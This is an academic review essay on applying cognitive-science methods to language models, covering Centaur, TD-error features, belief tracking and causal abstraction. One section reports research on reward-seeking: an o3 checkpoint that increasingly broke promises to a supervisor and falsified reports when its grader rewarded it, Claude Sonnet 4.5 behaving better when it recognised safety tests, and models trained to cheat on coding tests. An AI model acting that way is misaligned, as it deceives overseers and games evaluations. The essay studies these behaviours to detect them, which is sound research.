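In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu looked for signs that Centaur's method differs from people's. They found that much of its advantage over specialised cognitive models comes from patterns in the sequence of a person's choices, such as a tendency to repeat the previous choice. Centaur outperformed those models even without a description of the task. On some other tasks, it did worse than them when Xie and Zhu removed the record of earlier choices.

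Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. It still beat the cognitive models on all four, both when they deleted the instructions and when they replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not really understand instructions. But Centaur is meant to predict what a particular person will do, and a transcript in which that person keeps choosing other letters is good evidence that they are not following the order.

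In another test, which is harder to dismiss, Liu and Ding deleted everything except the choices, so that Centaur could not tell what the participants had seen or won. It still predicted choices better than the cognitive models did on two of the four tasks. Its advantage there must have come from something other than information about the task. Part of the reason may be that Binz and colleagues fitted each cognitive model with a single set of parameters for all the training participants, whereas Centaur could pick up an individual's habits from their earlier choices. However, Centaur was most accurate with the original text, so it does use some of the information about the task.

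Other critics gave Centaur tasks that expose human limits. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Bowers and colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that even human-like results on such tasks would have told psychologists little, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it. Da Pelo and colleagues tested language models that had no special training on human choices and received only information about the task. On one well-known decision task, some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Da Pelo and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-like performance that a system works as people do.

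Binz and colleagues' best defence is that an opaque model can help researchers build a clear one. They demonstrated this with an experiment in which people chose between two products after seeing which of four experts, some more reliable than others, had rated each product positively. They used DeepSeek-R1, a language model, to generate the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and follow the best expert if there is a tie. Written as a mathematical model, this rule scored 181.7 on a measure similar to BIC, where lower is better, while Centaur scored 72.5.

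The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not. In each case, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a better expert liked it. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which scored 71.7. The new model is as accurate as Centaur, and a person can read it. Centaur's predictions helped the researchers see how much of the behaviour was predictable and where the simple rule went wrong.

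But a different mechanism can also produce the new model's behaviour. Binz and colleagues concluded that people combine two simple strategies rather than adding up the ratings with a weight for each expert. In their equations, counting gives the experts weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, and following the best expert gives them weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If the model averages the two scores equally, it gives the same result as adding up the ratings with weights of 1, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. People's choices can show that these weights fit better than the ones in the original study, but not whether people use two strategies or one.

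### Subjects that have read about the experiment

A language model's training data may describe an experiment, its usual results and the theories that explain them, whereas Sternberg's participants had presumably never read about memory scanning. The model might therefore reproduce the human result from memory. New questions reduce this risk, but a model can still infer the likely answers from related text, as may have happened with the similarity ratings for musical pitch.

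*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) discusses a study in which GPT-4 filled in a clinical anxiety questionnaire. Its score was low at first, high after it read a story about a traumatic event, and in between after it then read a relaxation exercise. The exercise may have relieved a state like anxiety, or GPT-4 may have given the answers that usually follow such texts, and the scores fit both interpretations. Psychologists who study helplessness in rats don't have this problem, because rats can't have learned the behaviour from written descriptions of it.

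Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or tried to produce a similar state in one. None ruled out extrapolation from training text as an explanation. Only three tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, none conclusively. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking other models to predict the result from the text alone. If they can, the result does not distinguish a psychological state from a continuation of the text. If they repeatedly get it wrong, researchers have a reason to look inside the model.

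An experiment on people shows that responses that look identical in one condition can differ in another. Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received shocks after seeing it, another watched someone else receive them, and the third was only told to expect them. All three groups reacted the same way when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see consciously, the group that had only been told about the shocks no longer reacted.

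Participants can also guess what an experimenter hopes to find and behave accordingly. The psychologist Martin Orne called the hints they use demand characteristics. Language models can pick up such hints too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, behaved better in safety tests because it recognised them as tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of models that were told in a prompt what their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers, supposedly preferred. One model treated the stated preference as a trap and did the opposite. A researcher who looked only at its answer might have concluded that the grader's preferences did not affect its behaviour.

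### Self-reports that do not match behaviour

Psychologists take personality questionnaires seriously because people's answers help predict their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this also holds for language models. Further training to follow instructions made the models' answers more stable and made their traits correlate with one another much as people's do. Judged by their questionnaire answers alone, the models seemed to have personalities.

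Han and colleagues then gave 12 models tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. The risk-taking task was a card game in which a model decided how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some carried penalties. Only about 24% of the links between traits and behaviour were statistically significant. Of those, 52% went in the direction expected from research on people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Telling a model to be agreeable made it describe itself as much more agreeable but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to a user's opinion.

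The largest models did somewhat better. For Qwen3, with 235 billion weights, 82% of the links went in the expected direction, so the mismatch may be smaller in newer models. Some of the tasks may also measure something different in a model than in a person. Either way, a questionnaire score can't replace a measurement of behaviour, and it is even weaker evidence about the process that produces the behaviour.

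### Making rival explanations disagree

The usual remedy, as with process models, is to use a task on which the rival explanations predict different behaviour. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit most of the data well and still fail on the few conditions designed to decide between theories. They also recommend stating the "linking hypothesis", the assumption that connects a model's output to a human measurement. Wick, for example, uses reasoning tokens in place of response times. A model that fits well under one such assumption may fit poorly under another.

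Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied this approach to a problem in which two explanations normally predict the same behaviour. A model may do what its developers want because it follows their intentions, or because it is a reward-seeker, which does whatever it believes its grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

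Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that presented a false claim as true. The documents described what the grader rewarded but never showed an AI system acting on this information, so the models could not copy the behaviour. The researchers did not put the claims in a prompt because the models might not have believed them, or might have realised they were being tested.

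The first design failed when tested on models trained to please one particular authority, where the right answer was already known. For example, a model that aimed to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style of code, reasoned that the leadership would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Its behaviour changed by about as much whichever authority the documents described, so the test could not show which one it aimed to please.

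The final design set two authorities against each other. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader G prefers a behaviour f and that another authority D prefers the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy does f, the measure is

gap = R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

The gap is positive if the model follows its grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and zero if it ignores both.

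Højmark and colleagues applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the copy had learned | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
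| The grader rewards honesty, and OpenAI's leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 in the early version of the model and by about 68 in the late version. When its grader and its developers conflicted, the late version mostly followed the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave similar results.

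The researchers also used harmless preferences about code style, and set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Averaged over 14 tests, the gaps in favour of the grader grew during training, while the gaps between the other authorities changed little. This suggests the model did not simply become more responsive to authorities in general. Højmark and colleagues also checked several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

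The method mostly identified the right authority in the models that Højmark and colleagues had trained to please a particular one. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers think its training had not worked well enough. The method also gave larger gaps for two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained in a way that led them to cheat on coding tests. For one of them, the average gap on a question of coding style was 86 percentage points, up from 33 before that training.

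The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and training on the documents might have changed the models in unintended ways. Even so, the late version's behaviour is hard to reconcile with the idea that it mainly followed its developers' wishes. Ordinary tests could not have ruled out that idea.

Højmark and colleagues' measure does not show whether the model follows its grader because it values approval for its own sake or because it wants to avoid being changed by further training. These motives should lead to different behaviour once the grader can no longer affect anything the model wants, because a model that sought approval only to protect itself would then have no reason to seek it.

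## Searching a network for a fitted model's variables

Researchers who have a network's weights can use a process model fitted to its behaviour to decide what to look for inside it. At every step, the model assigns a value to each of its variables, such as how much a learner expects to win from a slot machine. If the network tracks something similar, part of its activity should rise and fall with those values.

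Neuroscientists have searched brains in much the same way. Since the 1990s, several experiments on people and other animals have linked the brain chemical dopamine to the temporal difference error, a variable from the theory of reinforcement learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) looked for the same variable in Llama 3 70B, an open language model with 70 billion weights.

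### A game with a delayed reward

Llama played a two-step game described in text. It first chose left or right, which led to an apple or an orange but earned no points. It then chose left or right again and received points that depended on both choices. Llama played 100 runs of 30 episodes each. The researchers chose at random in the first 7 episodes of every run so that Llama would see a range of outcomes. Llama often learned the best route, but a version with 8 billion weights did no better than chance.

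The temporal difference error, or TD error, is the gap that Q-learning calculates after each choice, as in DQN:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

The learner then adds α times this error to its old estimate, Q(s, a). Demircan and colleagues set γ to 0.99. They compared this learner with a myopic one, which has a γ of 0 and so ignores future rewards.

Suppose the Q-learner values going left at 3 and has already discovered that going right from the apple earns 9 points:

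| Event | Reward | Q-learner's TD error | Myopic learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes left and sees an apple | 0 | 0 + 0.99 × 9 − 3 = 5.91 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Goes right and gets 9 points | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

The Q-learner's error is large when the apple appears, before the learner receives any points, and the error raises the value of going left. The myopic learner never learns which fruit to aim for.

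Q-learning fitted Llama's choices best, with a negative log-likelihood of 2,729 (lower is better), compared with 2,864 for the myopic model and 5,745 for a model that repeated past choices. The repetition model did worse than chance, so beating it is only weak evidence for Q-learning. The advantage over the myopic model was statistically reliable across the 100 runs, but Q-learning typically gave Llama's choice a probability only 2–3% higher, in relative terms.

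A reviewer suggested a simpler alternative to Q-learning, which Demircan and colleagues tested for the version they published in 2025. This look-up model favours the action it took in the same situation during its best episode so far. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices better than the look-up model.

### From the fitted model to a feature

To search for the TD error, Demircan and colleagues recorded Llama's activations just before each choice. They trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the model's 80 blocks (an attention layer and the layer that follows it). The training data included games in which the points, or the results of the first choice, changed halfway through. These changes make the TD error jump, so a feature that tracks it should be easier to spot.

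They then calculated the correlation between each feature and the TD error of the Q-learning model. The best match, in block 34, had a correlation of 0.58. This feature jumped both when Llama received an unexpected reward and when it reached an unexpected fruit. A feature that only recorded points would not have reacted to the fruit.

A correlation of 0.58 means that the TD error accounts for about 34% of the variance in the feature. The rest may be noise, but the feature could also carry other information, or mainly track something related to the TD error, such as surprise. The researchers averaged the TD error over the last four steps, and they chose four because it suited both Llama's behaviour and its activations, so part of the correlation may come from that choice.

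To test whether Llama used the feature, the researchers replaced the activations in block 34 with the autoencoder's reconstruction, setting this one feature to zero. Neuroscientists call this kind of damage a lesion. After the lesion, Llama earned significantly fewer points, and its choices fitted Q-learning less well. As a control, the researchers switched off the feature in that block most weakly correlated with the TD error, and Llama's choices fitted Q-learning no worse than before.

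In another test, they made the feature strongly negative, and features in later blocks then matched Q-values and TD errors much less closely. The 2024 paper describes this change as clamping the feature by a value of −10, and the 2025 version describes it as scaling the feature by −10.

### What the lesion supports

The control lesion also used an autoencoder's reconstruction, so it accounts for any harm that the reconstruction's imperfections did to Llama's play. It is less useful for ruling out general damage, because a feature unrelated to the TD error may hardly matter for the game, and switching it off would then change nothing. A better control would be an equally active feature that is unrelated to the TD error but that later blocks rely on just as much.

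The lesion is good evidence that Llama's success at this game depends on a feature that resembles the TD error. Demircan and colleagues go further and conclude that language models implement TD learning. If Llama did, raising the feature after a choice should make Llama more likely to repeat that choice, by an amount that depends on the learning rate α. The lesion shows only that Llama plays worse without the feature, which would also happen if Llama needed the feature for something else. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not found the circuit that produces the feature, and that Q-learning does not perfectly match either Llama's behaviour or its activations.

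### A grid and a sequence of words

In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning programs. The researchers trained 50 of these programs to reach a goal in a 5-by-5 grid, and Llama read a record of each program's moves and points. It predicted the next move better when the points were correct than when they were random, so it was using the points as well as the sequence of moves. Llama's features matched the programs' Q-values better than they matched the values of a myopic learner. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, clearly made its predictions worse, while switching off weakly correlated features in the same blocks made very little difference.

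These correlations are higher than those in the two-step game, but they are weaker evidence about how Llama itself learns. A Q-learning program produced the moves, so Llama might represent that program's values to predict its next move.

The look-up model also predicted the moves in this grid about as well as Llama did, so the researchers tried a 7-by-7 grid with a new starting position in every episode. The look-up model's predictions stayed close to chance, while Llama still learned to predict the moves.

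The third task had no rewards. Llama read a sequence generated by a random walk among 15 words in three groups of five. Each word had four equally likely successors, so the best possible accuracy was 25%, and Llama averaged 24.3%. It could have achieved this by counting which words follow which. TD learning would instead produce a successor representation, which records how often each word is likely to appear in the future, giving less weight to later appearances. The TD error has the same form as before, with appearances of words in place of points.

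Llama's features had a correlation of up to 0.62 with the successor representation and up to 0.49 with a table of how often each word followed another. The gap was larger for the learning signals, where the best correlation was 0.60 for the TD error and 0.18 for a measure of how surprising each word was. Switching off the feature that best matched the TD error reduced Llama's accuracy to 18.9%, which is still better than the 7% or so expected from guessing among the 15 words. Later blocks quickly regained features that matched the TD error, so Llama may have a backup.

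For the 2025 version, Demircan and colleagues repeated most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Both had features with similar correlations, though neither played the two-step game as well as Llama. The replications did not include lesions, so the causal evidence still comes from one model.

### Lesions that do too much damage

Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025), in *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, used a similar approach to study exploration. In the game Little Alchemy 2, players combine elements such as water and fire to discover new ones. An element may be worth trying because the player has rarely used it, which Pan and colleagues call uncertainty, or because it makes many further combinations possible, which they call empowerment. For example, "human" leads to 83 new elements and "alien" to only one.

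In 500 attempts, people discovered an average of 42 elements, Llama 3.1 70B discovered 25, and o1 discovered 177. A regression on the choices showed that empowerment influenced people and o1 but had almost no effect on Llama, which relied mainly on uncertainty. Pan and colleagues then searched Llama for both variables. The best match for uncertainty was in layer 2, with a correlation of 0.73, and the best match for empowerment was in layer 72, at 0.55. The activity that best predicted Llama's choices was in layer 1.

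Pan and colleagues infer that Llama makes its choice before it has processed empowerment. But Llama tends to choose elements it has rarely used. Any layer that records how often an element has been used will therefore help predict the choice, even if Llama makes that choice much later.

Switching off the empowerment feature reduced Llama's already slight use of empowerment, as expected. Switching off the uncertainty feature made most of Llama's moves invalid, leaving too few to analyse. Llama may need that feature to understand the game at all. A player that can't make valid moves will also stop exploring uncertain options, so this result is only weak evidence about the feature's role in exploration.

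### Value and error in mathematical reasoning

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for similar variables in models solving mathematics problems. They took the variables from reinforcement learning theory rather than from a model fitted to the language models' behaviour. The value of an unfinished solution is the probability that the model will go on to reach the right answer. To estimate a paragraph's TD error, they had the model finish the solution several times starting before the paragraph and several times starting after it. If 3 in 10 attempts starting before it succeed and 8 in 10 starting after it succeed, the error is about 0.5.

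They found that less than 1% of the numbers in a layer were enough to predict value. In one Qwen model with 7 billion weights, they set the most predictive 1% in layer 2 to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2% to 37.0%, but was 77.0% when they set the same proportion of randomly chosen numbers to zero. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed by less than four percentage points.

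Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. The chosen numbers may matter because their activations are unusually large, and a detector trained on other solutions might select different ones. The contrast with factual recall may also arise because a mathematical solution is usually much longer than a factual answer, which gives a small disturbance at every token more chances to cause a mistake.

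### Looking for the causes of jealousy

The variables can also come from a theory about people. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (Shou and Guan, 2026) uses research about the jealousy people feel when someone outdoes them. According to this research, jealousy depends on the other person's superiority and on relevance, meaning how important the activity is to the jealous person's sense of who they are. Shou and Guan looked for both factors in eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

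For each factor, they used 200 pairs of short stories that differed only in that factor, and took the average difference in activations as its direction. They also found a direction for whether a story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday, which should have no effect on jealousy. After removing any overlap between the three directions, they measured new stories along each one and fitted the equation

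jealousy = β₀ + β₁ · superiority + β₂ · relevance + β₃ · weekday

where "jealousy" is the position of the model's activations along a fourth direction. Superiority and relevance had clearly positive weights in the middle and later layers, and the weight for weekday was close to zero. Adding the superiority or relevance direction to the activations raised the models' jealousy ratings, and subtracting it lowered them. The weekday direction had little effect. This is a more demanding control than the one in the Llama study, because the weekday direction also represents a real difference between the stories.

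Shou and Guan describe superiority as a switch that turns jealousy on and relevance as an amplifier. Their equation can't test this because, like LIME's linear model of the loan system, it has no term for the combination of the two. They labelled their stories with a rule that does work like a switch and an amplifier, and a linear equation would fit even that rule quite well:

| Superior rival | Relevant activity | Rating under the rule | Best linear fit |
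|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 0.25 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 1.75 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 2.75 |
| Yes | Yes | 5 | 4.25 |

If the four cases are equally common, the linear fit accounts for 79% of the variance, even though it wrongly predicts that relevance matters when there is no superior rival.

The study uses ideas from human psychology to explain how AI systems judge jealousy in stories. Shou and Guan suggest that developers could use the directions to detect a model that secretly resents a user or a competing AI system. Their experiments do not test this, since a model can judge that a character would be jealous without being jealous itself.

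### NeuroCogMap

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, using a network's internals to improve a cognitive model. They grouped sparse autoencoder features that respond to similar texts into "parcels", a term from brain mapping, and labelled each parcel by the texts that activate it most. Their main map, of Google's small Gemma2-2B model, has 270 parcels.

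Part of the study explains failures of AI systems. On TruthfulQA, the parcel labelled "Country Identification" was more active when the model gave a false answer, but on a set of plain factual questions it was more active when the answer was true. Its activity alone therefore can't identify a false answer. Sun and colleagues also adjusted parcels connected with refusing harmful requests. Gemma2-2B then refused 98.6% of the requests in the AdvBench test, up from 38.3%. But AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

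The part that produces cognitive models explains human behaviour. It uses data from people playing another two-step game. The standard account, the dual-systems model, assumes that people combine planning ahead with repeating whatever has paid off. Sun and colleagues tried to improve it as follows:

1. Use a language model to predict each person's choices.
2. Select the people whose choices it predicted better than the dual-systems model did.
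3. Identify the parcels associated with this advantage.
4. Give their descriptions to an AI agent, along with the behavioural data, and ask it which strategies the dual-systems model lacks.
5. Have a second agent turn the suggestions into a new model, and test it on data that played no part in its design.

The new model lets the balance between planning and repetition change with uncertainty, and it allows people to switch strategies according to a rule. Sun and colleagues scored it with the Akaike information criterion, or AIC, which is similar to BIC but adds 2 for each parameter. Lower is better:

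| Model | 206 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Original dual-systems model | 268.77 | 478.29 |
| Revised using behaviour alone | 268.73 | 473.53 |
| Revised using behaviour and parcels | 262.45 | 465.95 |

The agents had the same search budget for both revisions, so the parcel descriptions seem to have helped. But the improvement over the original model is only 2–3% of its score, and it doesn't show that the descriptions were accurate. A list of psychological terms might help an agent just by prompting it to try a wider range of equations. Giving the agent descriptions of randomly chosen parcels would test this.

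Binz and colleagues had similarly used Centaur's predictions to find where a simple rule for choosing products went wrong. Sun and colleagues add information from the language model's activations, but the final test is still how well the new equations predict people's choices. Those equations could be a good account of human choices even if the language model made its own predictions in a completely different way.

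## Testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm

Switching off a feature that resembles the TD error made Llama play worse, but this did not show that Llama uses the feature the way Q-learning uses the TD error. In a stricter test, researchers set an internal variable to a different, known value and check whether the network produces the exact answer the proposed algorithm would give with that value.

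The theory behind this test is called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's variables always has the same effect as making the matching changes inside the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the calculation finishes. The function ω turns i into the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables. A researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and run the algorithm, and should get the same values either way.

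Both functions depend on the alignment map, which matches activations to variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) formally defines the simplest kind of map, in which each variable has its own group of units. The groups don't overlap, and some units may belong to none.

### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network takes three numbers, X, Y and Z, and outputs their sum. It might compute X + Y first and then add Z, or compute Y + Z first and then add X. The two algorithms give the same output for every input, so nobody could tell from the outputs alone which one the network uses.

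An interchange intervention can distinguish the two algorithms. It uses a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 5, 9). In the first algorithm, the variable X + Y is 3 for the base and 9 for the source. Replacing the 3 with the 9 and then adding the base's Z gives 9 + 3 = 12. In the second algorithm, Y + Z is 5 for the base and 14 for the source, so replacing the 5 with the 14 and adding the base's X gives 1 + 14 = 15.

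The researcher now uses activation patching to make the same swap in the network, inserting activations from some location in the source run. If the output is 12, the location may hold X + Y, and if it is 15, the location may hold Y + Z.

A single pair of inputs is not enough, however. A location that held only Z would also give 12, because 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Changing the source to (4, 7, 10) separates these cases:

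| What the location holds | Output with source (4, 5, 9) | Output with source (4, 7, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| X + Y | 12 | 14 |
| Z only | 12 | 13 |
| Y + Z | 15 | 18 |
| X and Z | 15 | 16 |
| All three numbers, or their sum | 18 | 21 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 | 6 |

### Scoring a match and searching for one

Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers use many pairs of inputs and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

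IIA = pairs for which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap / all pairs

Researchers choose the location using some pairs and calculate the score on others. A high score means little if many of the swaps should have no effect. For example, if X + Y is the same for the base and the source, even a location that the network ignores will pass. On a task with only two possible answers, guessing gives a score of about 50%.

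Researchers usually try every layer in turn and, in a language model, the tokens where the variable might be stored. They must also choose which units in a layer to swap. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) started with no units and repeatedly added the one that most improved the match, up to a fixed limit.

Searching unit by unit fails if the network spreads a variable over units that also carry something else. Suppose the adding network has a layer with two units:

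p = 0.6(X + Y) + 0.8Z

q = 0.8(X + Y) − 0.6Z

and its output is 1.4p + 0.2q, which equals X + Y + Z. With the original base and source, swapping p gives 17.76, swapping q gives 6.24, and swapping both gives 18. No choice of units gives 12, although the network has clearly added X and Y together.

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2023, looks for directions instead of units. As *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes it, the method leaves the network and the algorithm unchanged and trains only the alignment. It learns a rotation of the layer's activations and assigns a few of the rotated coordinates to the variable. If P is the projection onto those directions, the swap is

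new h = P · h(source) + (I − P) · h(base)

where I leaves a list of activations unchanged. The new activations match the source along the chosen directions and the base along all the others. Training adjusts the rotation until the network gives the algorithm's answer after as many swaps as possible.

In the two-unit layer, the right direction is (0.6, 0.8), because 0.6p + 0.8q = X + Y. Swapping the value along this direction changes the units to p = 7.8 and q = 5.4, and the output is 12.

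The second algorithm can't pass the test at this layer. The bases (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) produce identical activations, but after a swap of Y + Z the answer should be 15 for the first and 16 for the second. Because the activations are identical, no alignment map could produce both answers.

Distributed alignment search has also found variables that a search for units missed. In one task, a network classifies two pairs of objects as alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. Psychologists have proposed that people judge each pair separately and then compare the two judgements. According to Geiger and colleagues, researchers could not match this algorithm to groups of units in a trained network, but it fitted after they rotated the activations.

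### How a language model tracks beliefs

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) applied the method to a much larger model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote simple stories in which two characters each do something to an object. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and the prompt explains that characters have beliefs only about what they did or saw. If asked what Bob believes the bottle contains, the model should answer "beer". If asked what he believes the cup contains, it should answer "unknown", unless the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions.

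Llama answered about 95% of the questions correctly when the stories had no such addition and 92% when they did. Prakash and colleagues proposed that it uses the following algorithm for the simpler stories:

1. Label each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. Store the labels of the matching character and object with each drink.
3. When a question arrives, look up the labels of the character and object it mentions, find the drink stored with the same labels, and retrieve that drink's own label.
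4. Use the drink's label to find the drink and retrieve the word for it.

Prakash and colleagues call steps 3 and 4 "lookbacks". In each, the model stores one copy of a label beside the information it may need later, and another at the token where it will need that information. Attention then matches the two copies.

The researchers tested step 4 with pairs of stories. For example, in one base story, Carla's cup comes second and contains coffee, and the question is about Carla's cup. In the source story, her cup comes first and contains tea. The researchers copied the activations at the last token of the source prompt into the same place in the base prompt. If those activations hold the word "tea", the answer should change from "coffee" to "tea". If they hold only the label "first", the model should look up the first drink in the base story and answer "beer".

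Swaps in layers 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer", and swaps after layer 56 produced "tea" in all 80 cases tested. "Beer" is not the correct answer to either story, just as 12 is not the correct sum for either the base or the source in the adding example. Simply carrying the word "tea" forward from the source story would not explain why the model answered "beer".

Earlier swaps supported steps 2 and 3. Swapping the activations at the two drink tokens changed the answer to the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Swapping the labels at the character and object tokens also changed the answer, in layers 20 to 34, but only when the researchers held the activations at the drink tokens fixed. Otherwise, both copies of each label changed together and still matched, and the answer mostly stayed the same, as expected if the network uses the algorithm.

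For stories in which one character can see the other, Prakash and colleagues proposed a third lookback, which connects the sentence about who can see whom with the later question. Changing the activations of that sentence made the model's answer reflect the other drink in layers 10 to 23, and changing the activations of the later tokens did so after layer 31. In the layers between, both changes were needed, as one would expect if two copies have to match. The researchers think the model retrieves the label of the character being watched, but stories with only two characters aren't enough to tell whether it does.

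Many of these experiments swapped all of a token's activations at once. This is crude because it moves everything stored there, but it doesn't require training a rotation, so there is very little room for overfitting. The researchers also trained a mask to select the few directions that mattered, and swapping only those directions gave the same results at the last token. Whole-token swaps gave similar results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

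The evidence covers only stories that the models answered correctly. When the researchers added a third character, object and drink, none of the three models could consistently handle stories in which characters saw one another. The algorithm therefore explains the models' success on simple stories but not their failures on harder ones.

### Why a powerful map can match anything

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any alignment map that can be reversed. Sutter and colleagues proved that with no further restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

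1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. Some activations in every layer lead to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough, and its layers are in a suitable order, for each variable to have a place.
5. The network already gives the right answers.

The proof uses a map that encodes which input the network received. For example, the map might turn a layer's activations into two numbers, either of which is enough to identify the input. The base input might become (17, 17) and the source input (42, 42). If the first number represents the algorithm's variable, replacing the base's first number with the source's produces (42, 17), a code that no real input has.

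The map must turn this code back into activations. No real input produces the code, so the map's builder can choose which activations it stands for. The 42 identifies the source and the 17 identifies the base, so the builder can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap and choose activations that make the network give that answer. Doing this for every possible swap gives an accuracy of 100%. Because the builder worked out the algorithm's answers, the network only had to preserve its inputs and be able to produce each answer.

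The proof does not apply to the two-unit adding network, because that network does not meet the second condition. But Sutter and colleagues show that language models with the usual design almost certainly meet that condition before training, and they argue that the other conditions are reasonable in practice.

Sutter and colleagues also trained non-linear maps, because proving that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it. They used the Pythia language models and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one variable records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. Changing its value from "second" to "first" should change the answer to "Kristi".

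The maps reached 100% accuracy on models whose weights were still random. These models could not do the task, so they did not meet the fifth condition. The maps also worked well on two small trained models, with 31 million and 70 million weights, that had never learned the task. On a model with 410 million weights, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the most powerful map was almost perfect from the start of training.

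The same problem can mislead researchers about where a network stores a variable. When Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment with pairs of objects, linear maps did much worse in the network's third layer than in the earlier ones. This seemed to show where the network kept its judgements about each pair, but the difference disappeared with non-linear maps.

The maps were limited in what they could learn. One implausible algorithm, which copies the first object before doing anything else, stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although a perfect map exists according to the theorem. The maps for the language models also scored poorly when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training.

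### What a linear map assumes

Rotations prevent the codebook trick. Once training has fixed the directions, the formula for the swap determines the new activations for every pair of inputs, so nobody can choose the result for each pair separately. In the Pythia experiments, the scores of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task, but they were sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may perform part of the task itself.

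Anyone who allows only linear maps assumes that the network stores each variable along a fixed set of directions. If it doesn't, the test can miss an algorithm that the network uses. Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store a symbol's identity in the direction of its activations and its position in their size. The same symbol in two positions lies along one line, so no linear map can separate the two positions. Other researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle, but a linear map can pick out the plane that contains the circle. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a large pretrained language model.

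Sutter and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how complex the map should be. A linear map may miss the right algorithm, but with an unrestricted map every algorithm passes the test. They know of no principled way to choose.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also be misleading. Such a map can combine a direction that distinguishes between inputs with one that changes the output, even when the two are unrelated in the network's own processing.

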